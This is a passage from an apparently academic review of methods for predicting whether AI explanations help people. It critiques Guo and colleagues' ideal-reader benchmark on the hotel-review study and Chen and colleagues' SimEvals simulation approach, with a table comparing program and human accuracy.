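Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. That may well be true, but they applied the method years after the results came out, and three sets of reviews are too few to show how often its predictions would be right.

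Their estimate for hotel reviews also looks generous. They say people's decisions without explanations captured about a fifth of the theoretic value. Those people were right 61.9% of the time, about 12 points better than guessing. For that gain to be about a fifth of what is possible, an ideal reader would have to score close to 100%, but BERT scored about 91% on the same collection.

One reason for caution is that the ideal reader's score is not a strict upper limit. Almost every review is unique, so nobody can estimate directly how often each possible review is fake. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar reviews and treat each group as one piece of evidence, but participants read the full reviews and might have used details that the grouping removed. The researchers also had to recreate the hotel explanations from Lai and Tan's description, because the published data did not include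 the ones participants saw.

The ideal reader also knows whether each highlighted word is evidence of deception or of honesty. Lai and Tan's participants did not know this, so most of them could not decode the information in the heatmap.

Random shading shows the framework's limits most clearly. Its 7-point gain came from people following the label more often. The behavioural value includes this gain as a benefit but doesn't distinguish it from a gain due to better understanding of the reviews. Guo and colleagues also assume, in describing how explanations might help imperfect readers, that people change their strategy only if they have evidence for doing so. This rules out pure persuasion, which probably accounts for much of what happened in this experiment.

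The benchmarks leave out attention for a similar reason. The ideal reader notices everything without effort, so the benchmarks can't show whether a hurried participant will look at an explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a calculation of this kind could have shown whether the examples or the ingredients contained more useful information, but not that people would trust the less helpful explanation more.

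Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must let people check the model's answer to be useful. An explanation that doesn't reveal the right answer can still help someone make better use of the information on the screen, as the highlights did under the second payoff in the invented example. That example shows only that such help is possible, and the reanalysis doesn't settle Fok and Weld's claim that it is rare in practice.

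The paper's most practical suggestion is to test a small group of people *without* explanations first. A designer can use their decisions to work out what information they are missing, then choose an explanation that supplies it. If they are missing very little, as with the beer reviews, the designer can skip the full experiment.

### Trained programs as stand-ins for participants

The ideal reader already knows what every piece of evidence means. Chen and colleagues instead train a small neural network to learn this from many examples, a method they call SimEvals (short for simulated evaluations). Each example contains what a participant would see, such as facts about a person and LIME's weights for those facts, along with the correct answer to the question participants have to answer. The trained network then answers the question for new cases. Its accuracy shows how well a learner can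 predict the answer from that information. A researcher can test a dozen explanations this way and try only the most promising on people.

Chen's team compared the program with people on three tasks. The first was predicting the output of the income model from Hase and Bansal's experiment. In the second, participants saw the length, height and predicted price of a piece of furniture and judged whether making it longer would raise the predicted price. In the third, they looked at plots of a model's behaviour and judged whether its training data contained an error, in which someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. The team recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers per condition for the second and third tasks. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each fact, so the curves serve as the explanation.

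| Task | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Furniture | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For the income and furniture tasks, these are the program's scores after 16 training cases, about as many as people had. For the data error, it received 1,000 data points from each model it judged.

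The furniture and data-error results are encouraging, because where one explanation gave the program a large advantage over another, it also gave people a significant one. LIME was the best explanation for furniture and close to useless for finding the data error, so ranking the methods the same way for both tasks would not have matched people's results. Small differences in the program's scores are less reliable, and Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore them. They also warn against reading the program's score as a forecast of people's accuracy. With LIME on the furniture task, some participants learned to use the weights and others did not, so their scores varied far more than those in the other groups.

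The income result is less impressive than it looks because LIME's display included its own estimate of the model's output, which gave the program the answer. When the researchers showed only LIME's weights, the program's accuracy after 16 cases fell to 86.3%, below its 89.2% with Anchor. LIME overtook Anchor again only when the program had 1,000 cases. Hase and Bansal's forward test did not leak the answer this way, but its results were too uncertain to rank LIME above Anchor.

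The result also depends on the choice of program. On the furniture task, a program built from decision trees scored 48% with LIME after 16 cases, but 99.6% after 64. A researcher who used it with 16 cases would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

Sun also uses a trained program's simulation score to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of explanations. But the meal experiments show that people may favour an explanation that leaves more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Language models are even riskier substitutes for people, since Poché and colleagues found that these models can largely ignore the explanation.

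All three SimEvals tasks are about a model, so they don't establish how well the method would predict decisions about the world. It may miss some useful kinds of help. Guo and colleagues point out that a general statement about a model's accuracy contains no information about any particular case, yet can still help people judge how far to rely on the model. A program could not use such a statement to tell a fake review from a genuine one, but in Lai and Tan's experiment, a true statement of the machine's accuracy helped people more than any explanation did.
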